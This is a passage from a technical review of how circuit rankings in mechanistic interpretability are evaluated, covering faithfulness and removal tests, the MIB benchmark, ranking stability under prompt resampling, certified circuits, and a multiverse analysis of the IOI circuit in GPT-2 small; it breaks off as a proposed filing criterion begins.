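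In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on rankings of attention heads in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using five tasks per model. They also measured specificity, which is the damage that removing the top heads does to the target task minus the average damage it does to the other tasks. Their summary score averages over circuit sizes, with extra weight on small circuits and no extra credit for values above 1.

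| Ranking | Removal | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Noising, signed scores | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Noising, absolute scores | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| EAP, signed scores | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| EAP, absolute scores | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG, signed scores | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG, absolute scores | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

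JuntaLearner, the paper's own method, learns a ranking by patching many sets of heads and rewarding the sets whose corruption does the most damage. MAttr, from another group, learns one by patching everything outside the circuit. Each method has an advantage on the test that resembles its training. MAttr beat JuntaLearner on faithfulness in 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, but lost to it on removal in 12 and on specificity in 13.

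Sorting by signed scores worked better than sorting by absolute size for all three methods that allow both, probably because a head that opposes the right answer lowers a circuit's score on either test. This doesn't make the signed ranking a better description of the mechanism, since Wang and colleagues had good reason to include two such heads in the IOI circuit.

Removal can also have a strong effect because it damages components that many tasks share. In Qwen3-1.7B, signed EAP-IG matched the best methods on removal in four of five tasks, but its specificity was negative in three, meaning that removing its top heads damaged other tasks more, on average, than the target task.

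JuntaLearner can hold later components at their original values during a patch, so that backups can't respond. In GPT-2 small, this ranks the main Name Movers above their backups, as most researchers would expect, whereas noising each group ranks the backups first. But full use of this option lowered all three test scores in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. The ranking that best matches a researcher's understanding of a circuit may therefore not score best on these tests.

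A circuit should also contain nothing superfluous. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests for whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in it, and whether the circuit is minimal. They applied the tests to six published circuits. The Docstring circuit, which completes Python documentation, passed the minimality test. In two circuits, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model. These tests can show that a list of components is too long, but a list that passes may still be one of several that work.

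### MIB and its leaderboard

MIB, a benchmark introduced by Mueller and colleagues, compares methods on a common set of faithfulness tests. It covers 12 combinations of model and task. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the tasks are IOI, addition, subtraction, multiple-choice questions and two sets of science questions. Each method's ranking yields circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the components or connections to all of them.

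MIB summarises the resulting faithfulness curve in two ways. CPR is the area under the curve, so higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better, and a circuit scores worse for exceeding the full model as well as for falling short.

When the benchmark came out in 2025, Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and methods that learn which components to keep did best. A competition later that year produced further gains, which *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) credits to combining several methods and filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. The entry described in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) combined several versions of EAP with a method that learns which connections to prune. It had the best CPR and CMD on both the public and private leaderboards at the time.

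By September 2026, MAttr led the official leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. At each training step, it picks a circuit size at random, keeps roughly that many of the highest-scoring components intact, patches the others and adjusts the scores to increase the logit difference.

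A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of about 1. MAttr's average of 5.6 means its circuits separate the right answer from the wrong one far more strongly than the full model does. This is impressive as optimisation, but odd evidence that the circuits explain what the model normally does.

Arora and colleagues point out two flaws in CPR. Because the logit difference has no upper limit, very high values at some circuit sizes can make up for poor ones at others. The area also uses a linear scale, so half of it comes from circuits with more than half of the components. Even a random order gets about 0.25 in that half, because its faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows to include every component. They therefore add a measure that gives small circuits more weight and counts only whether the right answer scores higher than the wrong one. On that measure,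 MAttr came first or close behind integrated gradients, depending on the type of component.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared MAttr's circuits with JuntaLearner's on MIB's public test data, using whole components instead of the connections in the leaderboard entry. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model. JuntaLearner did better on CMD, where lower is better, with an average of about 0.24 compared with about 0.92 for MAttr. MAttr led again on faithfulness when small circuits got more weight and scores above 1 got no extra credit. Which ranking does better therefore depends on how the benchmark reduces the same curve to a single number.

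Miller and colleagues showed that the choice of ablation can also change the standings. In response, *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) offers six checks on each circuit instead of a single faithfulness score.

MIB is more informative about where rankings differ. Arora and colleagues found that MAttr and the weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads similarly but disagreed clearly about MLP blocks. Exact patching and the other strong methods agreed with MAttr on the MLP blocks. This fits the disagreement between EAP-IG and RelP over MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B and suggests that an auditor should be most suspicious of a fast gradient method's ranking of MLP blocks.

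### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness can identify the better of two circuits of the same size. They calculated each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts as the KL divergence between its output probabilities and the full model's. They then ran the circuit on 100 new prompts, replacing all activations outside it with activations from other prompts, and measured how often its answer matched the full model's. For one task, they instead measured how often the answer was acceptable. They counted a pair as misranked when the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

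In the first experiment, the researchers used published circuits for four tasks rather than searching for new ones. They swapped some of each circuit's connections or heads for others and compared the altered versions. With resampled activations, faithfulness misranked 4.4 to 7.8% of pairs, depending on the task. With zero ablation, it misranked 53.4% of pairs on the greater-than task, which is worse than chance. In those pairs, the circuit with the higher faithfulness gave an acceptable answer 25.5 percentage points less often.

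The second experiment compared circuits that automated methods had found on the same four tasks. ACDC removes connections one at a time if patching them makes little difference, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The table gives the share of misranked pairs and, in brackets, the average loss in percentage points from following the score.

| Method that found the circuits | Resampled activations | Averages | Zeros |
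|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

With resampled activations, most of these mistakes make little difference. Each prompt ran with three sets of replacement activations, so on a task with one answer per prompt, one percentage point is only three answers out of 300. An auditor choosing between two circuits with nearly equal behaviour would lose little by picking the wrong one, though the choice could change which heads the auditor identifies as the cause. Zero ablation is much less reliable, partly because the test on new prompts used resampled activations, which favours scores calculated the same way.

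Changing the output measure didn't help. With resampled activations, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of all these pairs, the logit difference 16.4% and the difference in probabilities 17.6%. Across the three kinds of ablation, all three measures ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, so a ranking can be wrong even when the measures agree.

Geng and colleagues attribute the mistakes to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit receive inputs from outside it, and replacing those inputs changes what the components compute. A circuit can then score well because the replacements do little to disrupt it. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the outside signals to their normal values. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the order on both the original and the new prompts. Restoring about 5% of the possible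 groups of signals was enough for 60 pairs.

This is good evidence that the surroundings affect the score, but weaker evidence that distortion explains most mistakes. The search tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and a similar search might also overturn some correct orders. KL divergence and agreement on the answer also measure different things, so they could order some pairs differently even without distortion.

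### Models with a known circuit

The most direct way to judge a ranking is to test it on a model whose circuit researchers already know. InterpBench provides small, partly synthetic transformers with specified circuits, and Geng and colleagues used them for ten further tasks. A ranking method has failed if it misses the specified components in one of these models.

Faithfulness scores can also favor the worse circuit. On one of the ten tasks, altered circuits scored higher than the known circuit in 71.7% of comparisons under zero ablation. On average, those altered circuits agreed with the full model 61 percentage points less often than the known circuit did.

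Agreement with the full model doesn't identify the known circuit either. The known circuits gave the model's answer 97.3 to 100% of the time. EAP-IG's circuits, which had the same number of connections, matched or exceeded this on average in all ten tasks. A researcher who didn't already know which circuit the model's designers had specified would have had no reason to prefer it. The published Docstring circuit, by contrast, passed Shi and colleagues' minimality test but reproduced the model's answer only 34% of the time in this study.

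Even when a circuit is known, a method's score against it could depend on how researchers interpret it. InterpBench specifies which components to keep, but Geng and colleagues compared sets of connections, so they had to convert one into the other. For one task, copying the 30 listed connections would have left out part of the computation, so they kept all 587 outgoing connections from the listed components. They excluded another task because they couldn't resolve the conversion.

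Success on these models also may not carry over to an ordinary language model. With resampled activations, KL divergence misranked 8.7% of pairs of discovered circuits on InterpBench, about half its rate on the four tasks with pretrained models.

### What each test can settle

A test can settle a dispute between two rankings only after the researcher has decided what the top components are supposed to do. If they are supposed to be enough to produce the behaviour, faithfulness is the relevant test, preferably with resampled activations and a separate check on new prompts. A faithfulness test can't show that the full model depends on the components. Removing them can show this, but the researcher also has to measure damage to other tasks before calling them specific to the behaviour.

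Causal scrubbing is most useful for rejecting a claim that some component carries no relevant information. A clear drop in performance is strong evidence against the claim on the dataset tested. If performance holds up, that is weaker evidence for the claim, especially if the researcher has looked only at average performance.

Known circuits and MIB help an auditor with the earlier choice of which method to use. If a method fails on a known circuit, there should be a good explanation for the failure before anyone relies on the method elsewhere. A high place on MIB is a reason to try a method first. Neither can show that the method's ranking is right for a different model and a different fault, so the auditor still has to run the relevant test on the model under investigation.

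## How stable is a ranking when the method stays the same?

Suppose two methods share only four of their top ten heads. To judge whether the methods disagree, an auditor needs to know how many of the first method's top ten heads would remain in its top ten on a new sample of prompts. If only about four would, the small overlap between the two methods is no evidence that they differ.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how circuits vary between methods and between samples of prompts. They searched for greater-than circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with seven versions of EAP, and plain EAP's circuit had a Jaccard index of 0.42 with the most central of the seven. When they used only EAP-IG and resampled the prompts, the circuits had a mean Jaccard index of 0.33 with one another. Resampling alone could therefore explain a difference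 as large as plain EAP's, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because a central circuit tends to overlap more with the others. Another version's circuit had an index of only 0.09 with the central one, which is harder to explain by resampling.

### Resampling the prompts

A connection's score can vary widely between prompts even when the method stays the same. When Méloux and colleagues patched every connection in GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time, the standard deviation of a connection's score was often about half its mean. With plain EAP, it often exceeded the mean.

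Averaging over prompts reduces this noise. With 100 independent prompts, a standard deviation across prompts of half the mean gives a standard error of 5% of the mean, and a standard deviation equal to the mean gives 10%. Errors this small won't displace a component that is far ahead, but they can easily reorder components whose scores differ by a few per cent.

Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to see the effect on circuits. The bootstrap imitates new samples by drawing prompts from the existing dataset with replacement. A resample of the original size contains about 63% of the original prompts, some of them more than once. They ran the EAP-IG search on 100 resamples and compared the circuits in pairs. They also repeated the search on newly generated datasets and, for two of the three tasks, on paraphrased prompts. The exception was subject–verb agreement, in which the model must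 continue with a singular or plural verb.

| Model and task | Resampled prompts | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, greater-than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
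| Llama-3.2-1B, agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should average at least 0.8 over 100 or more resamples to be called stable. Only one of these eight combinations reaches that average.

Resampling changed the circuits more than new prompts did, which is strange because two bootstrap resamples should, in theory, differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size. The experiments probably differed in some other way, such as the number of prompts. The circuits also differed in quality. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, circuits from resamples gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. The bootstrap figures may therefore overstate how much a circuit would change on new data.

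Changing a single connection also shifts the Jaccard index more when circuits are small. The IOI circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had between 3 and 12 connections, depending on the version of the method. Two six-connection circuits that share five connections have an index of 5/7, or 0.71.

Seth and colleagues describe EAP-IG's circuits as highly stable across data resamples. Both accounts could be right, because Seth and colleagues' toolkit scores whole components or neurons, whereas Méloux and colleagues counted connections. Larger units can be much more stable, as the difference between MLP blocks and neurons in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* suggests.

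#### A steadier estimate

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the instability to the way EAP-IG averages slopes. Let $a^k$ be an activation and $g_k$ the slope at step $k$ on the path from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. EAP-IG weights all the slopes equally. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, weights each slope by how far the activation moves during that step:

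$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a^{k+1}-a^k)$$

Suppose an activation rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, while the slopes are 1, 0 and 1. The true effect is 2/3, which is also the CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average slope of 2/3 and gets 10/9. It would therefore rank this component above a correctly scored component with a true effect of 1.

For each task, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. CEAP's circuits generally overlapped across prompt sets at least as much as EAP-IG's did. This doesn't show that CEAP finds better components, because a method that always returned the same circuit would be perfectly stable, and CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful.

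### Rewording the prompts

The paraphrases in the table changed the circuits relatively little, but none of them involved subject–verb agreement. Wu and colleagues searched for a circuit in GPT-2 small separately for each of 1,000 agreement prompts, drawn from different sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

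A possible reason is that the noun that determines the verb is in a different place in each template. In "The teachers the parents", it is the last word. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", it comes much earlier, so the model probably relies more on attention heads to bring that information forward. Wu and colleagues found a Jaccard index of 0.13 between the circuits for two prompts of these kinds. On the first kind of prompt, the full model gave the right verb forms 0.12 more probability than the wrong ones, but the other prompt's circuit gave the wrong forms 0.22 more than the right ones.

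Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find one comprehensive circuit for a task, because people can phrase the task in endless ways. A more immediate problem for an importance ranking is that the average depends on how many prompts come from each template. Resampling individual prompts misses this uncertainty because it keeps the mix of templates roughly constant. An auditor can resample whole templates instead. Wang and colleagues used 100,000 IOI prompts from 15 templates, so the sample size for this purpose is 15.

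### Variation that comes from the metric

A circuit's faithfulness can also vary wildly from prompt to prompt. Wu and colleagues measure this with

$$\text{unfaithfulness} = \left|1 - \frac{\text{circuit's effect}}{\text{full model's effect}}\right|$$

where the effect is the change in the output measure between the corrupted and clean prompts. On one agreement prompt, a circuit of 31 connections scored 0.27, but a larger circuit scored about 80.

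Most such extremes come from the tiny denominators that also distorted Miller and colleagues' percentages. If the full model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.06, unfaithfulness is 5, although the two differ by only 0.05. If the effects are 0.50 and 0.40, the difference is twice as large but unfaithfulness is only 0.2. Wu and colleagues found that prompts with a small effect tended to have the worst unfaithfulness, while the undivided difference tended to grow with the effect. They recommend adding up the effects over all prompts before dividing, as Wang and colleagues did.

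They call this variance largely benign, but division explains only part of it. When the model's effect is small, the importance scores are also spread over more connections, so a circuit of fixed size leaves out a larger share of the total. The division affects only faithfulness scores, so it can't explain why EAP-IG selects different connections after resampling.

### How many prompts a shortlist needs

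Li and colleagues prove a bound on how far apart two scores must be for a sample to reliably identify the top $m$ heads. They score each head by direct logit attribution on two matched prompts with different symbol counts, take the difference, and average it over $n$ independent pairs of prompts. The parameter $\nu$ limits how widely the differences scatter around their true mean, and for a normal distribution it can be the standard deviation.

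With probability at least $1-\delta$, every one of the $|H|$ averages lies within $\nu\sqrt{2\ln(2|H|/\delta)/n}$ of its true value. The heads on either side of the cut-off could each be wrong by that amount in opposite directions. The sample therefore gives the correct top $m$ if the absolute true scores at ranks $m$ and $m+1$ differ by more than

$$2\nu\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Pythia-410M has 24 layers of 16 heads, so $|H|$ is 384. If $\delta$ is 0.05, the gap must exceed about $0.88\nu$ with 100 pairs of prompts and $0.28\nu$ with 1,000. A gap of $0.1\nu$ would need about 7,700 pairs.

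The bound is conservative, so a sample can give the right list even when the gap is smaller. For two heads chosen in advance, with independent and normally distributed errors, a difference of $0.28\nu$ would be statistically significant with 100 pairs. The bound requires a gap about three times as large because it covers all 384 heads at once.

The bound covers only sampling error in one attribution score. A head can rank securely in the top ten by direct logit attribution and still have little effect when removed. The pairs must also be independent, so rerunning the same prompts adds nothing. In three of Li and colleagues' four symbol arrangements, all prompts with the same count are identical, so agreement between repeated runs doesn't show whether the results would hold for other prompts. In the fourth, which shuffles the symbols, the head sets from three runs had Jaccard indices as low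 as 5/9.

### Intervals for ranks

An auditor can estimate the uncertainty in each head's rank without assuming a value for $\nu$. They start with a table of scores, with one row per prompt and one column per head. They draw as many rows as the table has, with replacement, average each column and rank the heads by these averages. After repeating this 1,000 times, they can report the range that contains the middle 95% of each head's ranks. If the original ranking uses a simple average of scores over prompts, the resampling requires no further runs of the model.

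Suppose the first head has an average score of 2.00, the tenth 0.52 and the eleventh 0.50, each with a standard error of 0.05 and independent errors. The first head will rank above both in practically every resample. The tenth and eleventh will swap places in about 39% of resamples, because the standard error of their difference is 0.07, more than three times the difference itself.

Membership of the top ten is least certain near the cut-off, where scores are often almost equal. Heads much further down may have even wider rank intervals but still stay out of the top ten. It is useful to report how often each head makes the top ten as well as its rank interval. If that frequency is near 50%, any description of the head as inside or outside the top ten should include the figure.

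Méloux and colleagues report such frequencies for connections in greater-than circuits, though they varied the method's settings as well as the data. Of 32,491 possible connections in GPT-2 small, 464 appeared in at least one of 330 circuits, 94 appeared in at least 30% of them, and only a few appeared in more than 80%. Even with this much variation, most connections never appeared in any circuit, so the uncertainty was limited to which of a few hundred belonged.

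Bootstrap intervals can make a lucky result look more stable than it is. If all the heads had the same true score, one would still come first by chance, and it would tend to come first in the resamples too because they reuse the same prompts. A new set of prompts is a better check on the leading heads.

### Comparing with chance

Some component always ranks first, even if none of them matters. If all 144 heads in GPT-2 small had a true effect of zero and the errors in their scores were normally distributed, we would expect six or seven heads to score more than two standard errors from zero.

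A well-known 2009 brain-imaging study made the same point with a dead salmon. Researchers showed the salmon photographs of people in an MRI scanner, and an analysis that didn't correct for the number of tests found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) describes similar results in AI, such as plausible features found in randomly initialised transformers and circuits found in small random networks.

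To guard against this, the paper recommends running the same analysis on $B$ randomised copies of the model. The researcher chooses a statistic $T$, such as the damage from removing the top ten heads, and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random models with } T \text{ at least as high as the real model's}}{B+1}$$

Twenty random models are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is then 1/21.

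The paper's own tests used probes, simple classifiers that predict information from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomly reinitialised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than their random copies.

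A completely random model may be too weak a baseline for a component ranking. It couldn't do the IOI task, so its top heads would have little performance to support. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests reinitialising only one block or using a partly trained model, and either could be a harder test.

A separate test compares the selected heads with random sets from the same trained model, to see whether the ranking picks out more important heads than chance would. Li and colleagues selected eight heads in Pythia-410M using only strings of symbols, then zeroed them while the model judged which of two statements had more reports in its favour. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with only 0.8 for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer, so neither the number of heads nor their depth explains the effect. Zeroing eight heads selected on the reports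 themselves lowered accuracy by 15.2 points. Beating a random set is therefore strong evidence that a ranking contains useful information, but weak evidence that it found the most important heads.

Li and colleagues also checked whether their search could have produced a good result just by trying many sets. For the shuffled arrangement, they repeated the whole selection 99 times with scrambled labels on the paired prompts. The p-value was 0.01, the lowest 99 trials allow. Scrambling the labels only after choosing the heads would not have accounted for the advantage the search gives.

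### What a stability certificate guarantees

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee against the worst possible small change to a dataset. Their procedure deletes each prompt with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, runs an existing circuit search on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component is certified as in the circuit if the search would include it with probability above a threshold $\tau$, and as out if the search would exclude it with probability above $\tau$. Otherwise the procedure abstains. The results hold with 99.9% confidence for up to $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions of prompts, where

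$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

The formula works because random deletion often removes the edited prompts anyway. For image models, Anani and colleagues set $p_{\text{del}}$ to 0.6 and $\tau$ to 0.95, which gives $r = 1$. If someone replaces one prompt, deletion removes it 60% of the time, and the search then runs on the same data as before. The component's inclusion probability can therefore fall by at most 40 percentage points, from above 95% to above 55%, which is still a majority.

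This argument guarantees only that the majority stays the same, so a certified component won't switch from in to out or from out to in. Anani and colleagues state the result more strongly, as an unchanged decision, but a component at 96% could drop to 56%, and a rerun with the same threshold would then abstain on it.

Protecting against larger changes requires deleting many more prompts. With $\tau$ still at 0.95, deleting 90% of the prompts gives $r = 5$, and deleting 99% gives $r = 59$. The search must then run on very small samples, which is practical only with a large dataset. A bootstrap resample of 100 prompts leaves out about 37 of them, a much bigger change than one substitution. However, it shows only what typically happens, while the certificate covers the worst case.

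Removing the unstable connections made circuits smaller in GPT-2 small. With EAP-IG as the underlying search, the certified IOI circuit reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the model's connections, compared with 30% for the ordinary circuit. For greater-than, the figures were 1% and 4%. Anani and colleagues chose the best settings for each task, so an auditor who fixes the settings in advance may see smaller gains.

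The certificate applies to one search method and one dataset, and doesn't cover the order of the components within the circuit. Replacing every prompt with a new template would usually exceed the permitted number of edits. Abstention means that a component's place in the circuit depends too much on the sample, not that the component is unimportant.

A stable answer can be arbitrary. If two components can each do the same job, like A and B in the toy model, a search that always breaks the tie in favour of A will return A from every sample. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how a different experiment can settle a similar case, in which the output is on whenever A or B is on. Forcing B on turns on the model's output, which the circuit with only A fails to predict. The same test with A rules out the circuit with only B, so the only circuit that passes is the one containing both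 components.

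## What happens to an audit's conclusion when the analysis is varied?

A ranking can change a lot without changing an auditor's conclusion. If heads 9.6 and 9.9 swap places, it is still true that late attention heads copy the name to the output. Disagreement between analyses does more harm when it changes the conclusion.

This has already happened in published research. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies of how neural networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Chughtai and colleagues proposed one explanation in 2023, and Stander and colleagues proposed another in 2024. Both studies looked credible, but they contradicted each other about the mechanism, and their methods were too different for the experiments to be compared directly. In 2025 a third team fitted both explanations into one framework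 and showed that each was partly right. Until then, someone who had read only one of the papers had little reason to think its conclusion was incomplete.

An experiment from August 2026 tried to measure how often this happens for a single behaviour, the IOI task in GPT-2 small, by running the analysis in thousands of ways and counting the different conclusions.

### 15,840 analyses of one behaviour

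The researcher listed seven choices an analyst makes when searching for a circuit, including the output measure and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation, so a competent analyst could defend it. Combining the options gave 15,840 specifications. Psychologists call this design a multiverse analysis.

The researcher also pre-registered the experiment by publishing the grid, the rules and the hypotheses before the main run, so nobody could choose the options afterwards to make the disagreement look large.

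A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short, structured statement of the kind a company might include in its technical documentation under the EU's AI Act. The statement includes the band of layers where the circuit lies and a size class. Identical circuits always get the same statement, so differences in an analyst's wording can't create disagreement.

Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a claim. The most common claim accounted for 41.1% of them. One of the two most common claims was that the behaviour is in the early layers, and the other was that it is in the late layers.

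Two conclusions that name different bands of layers could both be partly right. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has heads in both the first and the last layers. A conclusion that names only one band has to leave out some of these heads, and the analysis settings may determine which ones. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from compressing a circuit into a short statement.

### The flip rate

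The experiment's main result is the flip rate, the share of all pairs of specifications that give different claims. If claim $c$ accounts for a share $p_c$ of a large number of specifications, the flip rate is very nearly

$$F = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2$$

The measured flip rate was 73.2% (95% confidence interval 72.5–73.8%). The analyses were about as divided as if each had picked one of four claims at random, which would give a rate of 75%. Two equally common claims would give 50%, and a 90–10 split would give 18%.

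Agreeing on some of the choices in advance would help:

| What the two analyses have in common | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Only the model and the task | 73.2% |
| The output measure as well | 59.4% |
| Circuit size as well, with size left out of the claim | 27.1% |

Of the seven choices, the output measure had the most influence, but two analysts who agreed on it would still reach different claims more than half the time, so standardising a single setting is a weak remedy. The last row, which doesn't hold the output measure fixed, has a flip rate of 27.1%, still above the limit the researcher set in advance.

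### How much of the disagreement is about size?

A threshold rule set the circuit size, which wasn't one of the seven choices. The circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000, out of about 32,500 in the model. A third had 10 connections and another 27% had 10,000. Since the claim includes a size class, many pairs were bound to differ regardless of what they implied about where the behaviour is located.

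The researcher also compared circuits of equal size with random circuits of that size:

| Connections | Circuits found | Flip rate, circuits found | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
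| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

With up to 200 connections, circuits found by the searches supported steadier claims than random circuits did, so the searches were picking up something about the model or the task even though their results varied. This is the experiment's best evidence that circuit searches don't return only noise.

The random circuits were steadier at sizes from 500 to 2,000 connections, probably because a large random sample of connections resembles the whole model, so its summary changes little from one sample to the next. Random circuits of 1,000 connections all give the same location for the behaviour, even though they were chosen without looking for it. Agreement between analyses is therefore poor evidence for their shared claim unless random circuits would disagree.

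The flip rate for circuits of equal size, 27% on average, also differs sharply between larger and smaller circuits. The two largest sizes, which supply about 40% of the equal-size pairs, never produced a flip. Without them, the rate is about 45%. An auditor working with circuits of up to 2,000 connections should expect a flip rate closer to 45% than to 27%.

### Do the different circuits do the same thing?

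The circuits overlapped little, with a median Jaccard index of 4% between pairs. This is partly because they differed in size. A circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside one of 10,000 has an index of only 0.1%.

Two circuits can overlap little and still work the same way, as the copying circuits in the Pythia models did. If the circuits here also shared one mechanism, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. The researcher therefore recorded whether each circuit got each prompt right and compared the results.

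On average, two circuits had the same result on 60.3% of prompts, but most of this agreement would occur by chance. If two circuits each get 72% of prompts right and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on about 52% of prompts and both wrong on about 8%, so they will agree on about 60%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In this experiment it was 0.015, and it stayed between 0.016 and 0.047 when the researcher compared circuits of the same size. The circuits had similar accuracy but were correct on different prompts.

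The researcher concludes that the circuits aren't interchangeable and that the conflicting claims aren't different descriptions of the same mechanism. The first conclusion follows from the numbers, but the second is less certain because kappa would be low for other reasons at the smallest and largest sizes.

Accuracy rose from 51% to 95% as the circuits got larger. An accuracy of 51% is close to chance, so there is no reason to expect two such circuits to be right on the same prompts. At 95%, both circuits do the task, and kappa depends on whether their few errors fall on the same prompts. A kappa near zero is therefore good evidence that many of the small circuits don't work, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 small solves the task in many ways.

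The flip rate also depends on whether the analysis includes circuits that do no better than guessing. An auditor would probably discard such a circuit before writing anything down. If the researcher had done so, many of the 2,492 smallest circuits might have dropped out, and the remaining claims could have been either more consistent or less consistent.

Another pre-registered hypothesis was that the claims would differ more than the circuits' behaviour. Two circuits gave different results on 39.7% of prompts, while the claims differed for 73.2% of pairs. The gap of 33.4 percentage points is well above the 10 points the researcher had required. But when circuits had the same size, the gap was below 10 points at six of the ten sizes and negative at five of those. Only circuits with 500 to 2,000 connections support the hypothesis. The researcher warns that the overall figure would mislead on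 its own.

### Is 73.2% the chance that two auditors would disagree?

If auditors chose their settings at random from this grid, two auditors would agree as often as two randomly chosen settings do. Real auditors tend to use default settings and copy well-known papers, so they may agree more often. They may also agree less often, since they can use software or methods that aren't in the grid.

The flip rate counts every specification that produced a claim equally, so it depends on which ones did. More than half (52.3%) produced no claim, and these failures were spread unevenly across output measures, so some measures have more weight than others. One of the seven search objectives in the software's documentation doesn't run at all on IOI, the software's standard example.

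Suppose 100 specifications use one output measure and all give "early", while 100 use another and all give "late". The flip rate is 50%. If 75 of the second group fail to produce a claim, the flip rate drops to 32%, even though the two measures still disagree completely.

The software lacks some defensible options, such as optimal ablation. Adding them would lower the measured flip rate if they mostly gave the most common claim, so the researcher is wrong to conclude from their absence that the measured rate is a lower bound for the field as a whole.

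The confidence interval is narrow because it reflects thousands of specifications, but they all used one model and one task, and adding more would not show what happens with others. A larger model has more layers and connections, which leaves more room for claims to differ, though its circuits might also be more distinct. The researcher names this as the limitation most likely to change the result.

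A pre-registered replication on Pythia-160m, a model from another family that can do the same task, should help. It uses a smaller grid and three random seeds instead of five, and the plan defines what would count as a failure to replicate. The researcher had not yet run it when the GPT-2 results came out.

There is little reason to doubt the calculations, because the researcher computed the flip rate in three ways, including a direct comparison of every pair, and a script recalculated all the main figures from the raw results. The finding also fits what Miller and colleagues saw when they changed the ablation method for a fixed IOI circuit. The experiment gives strong evidence that defensible settings can lead to contradictory statements about this model, but an auditor of another system can learn very little from the exact flip rate.

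### The filability criterion

The researcher proposes a test for deciding whether a claim is stable enough to file with a regulator. The company (or whoever files the claim) does the following:

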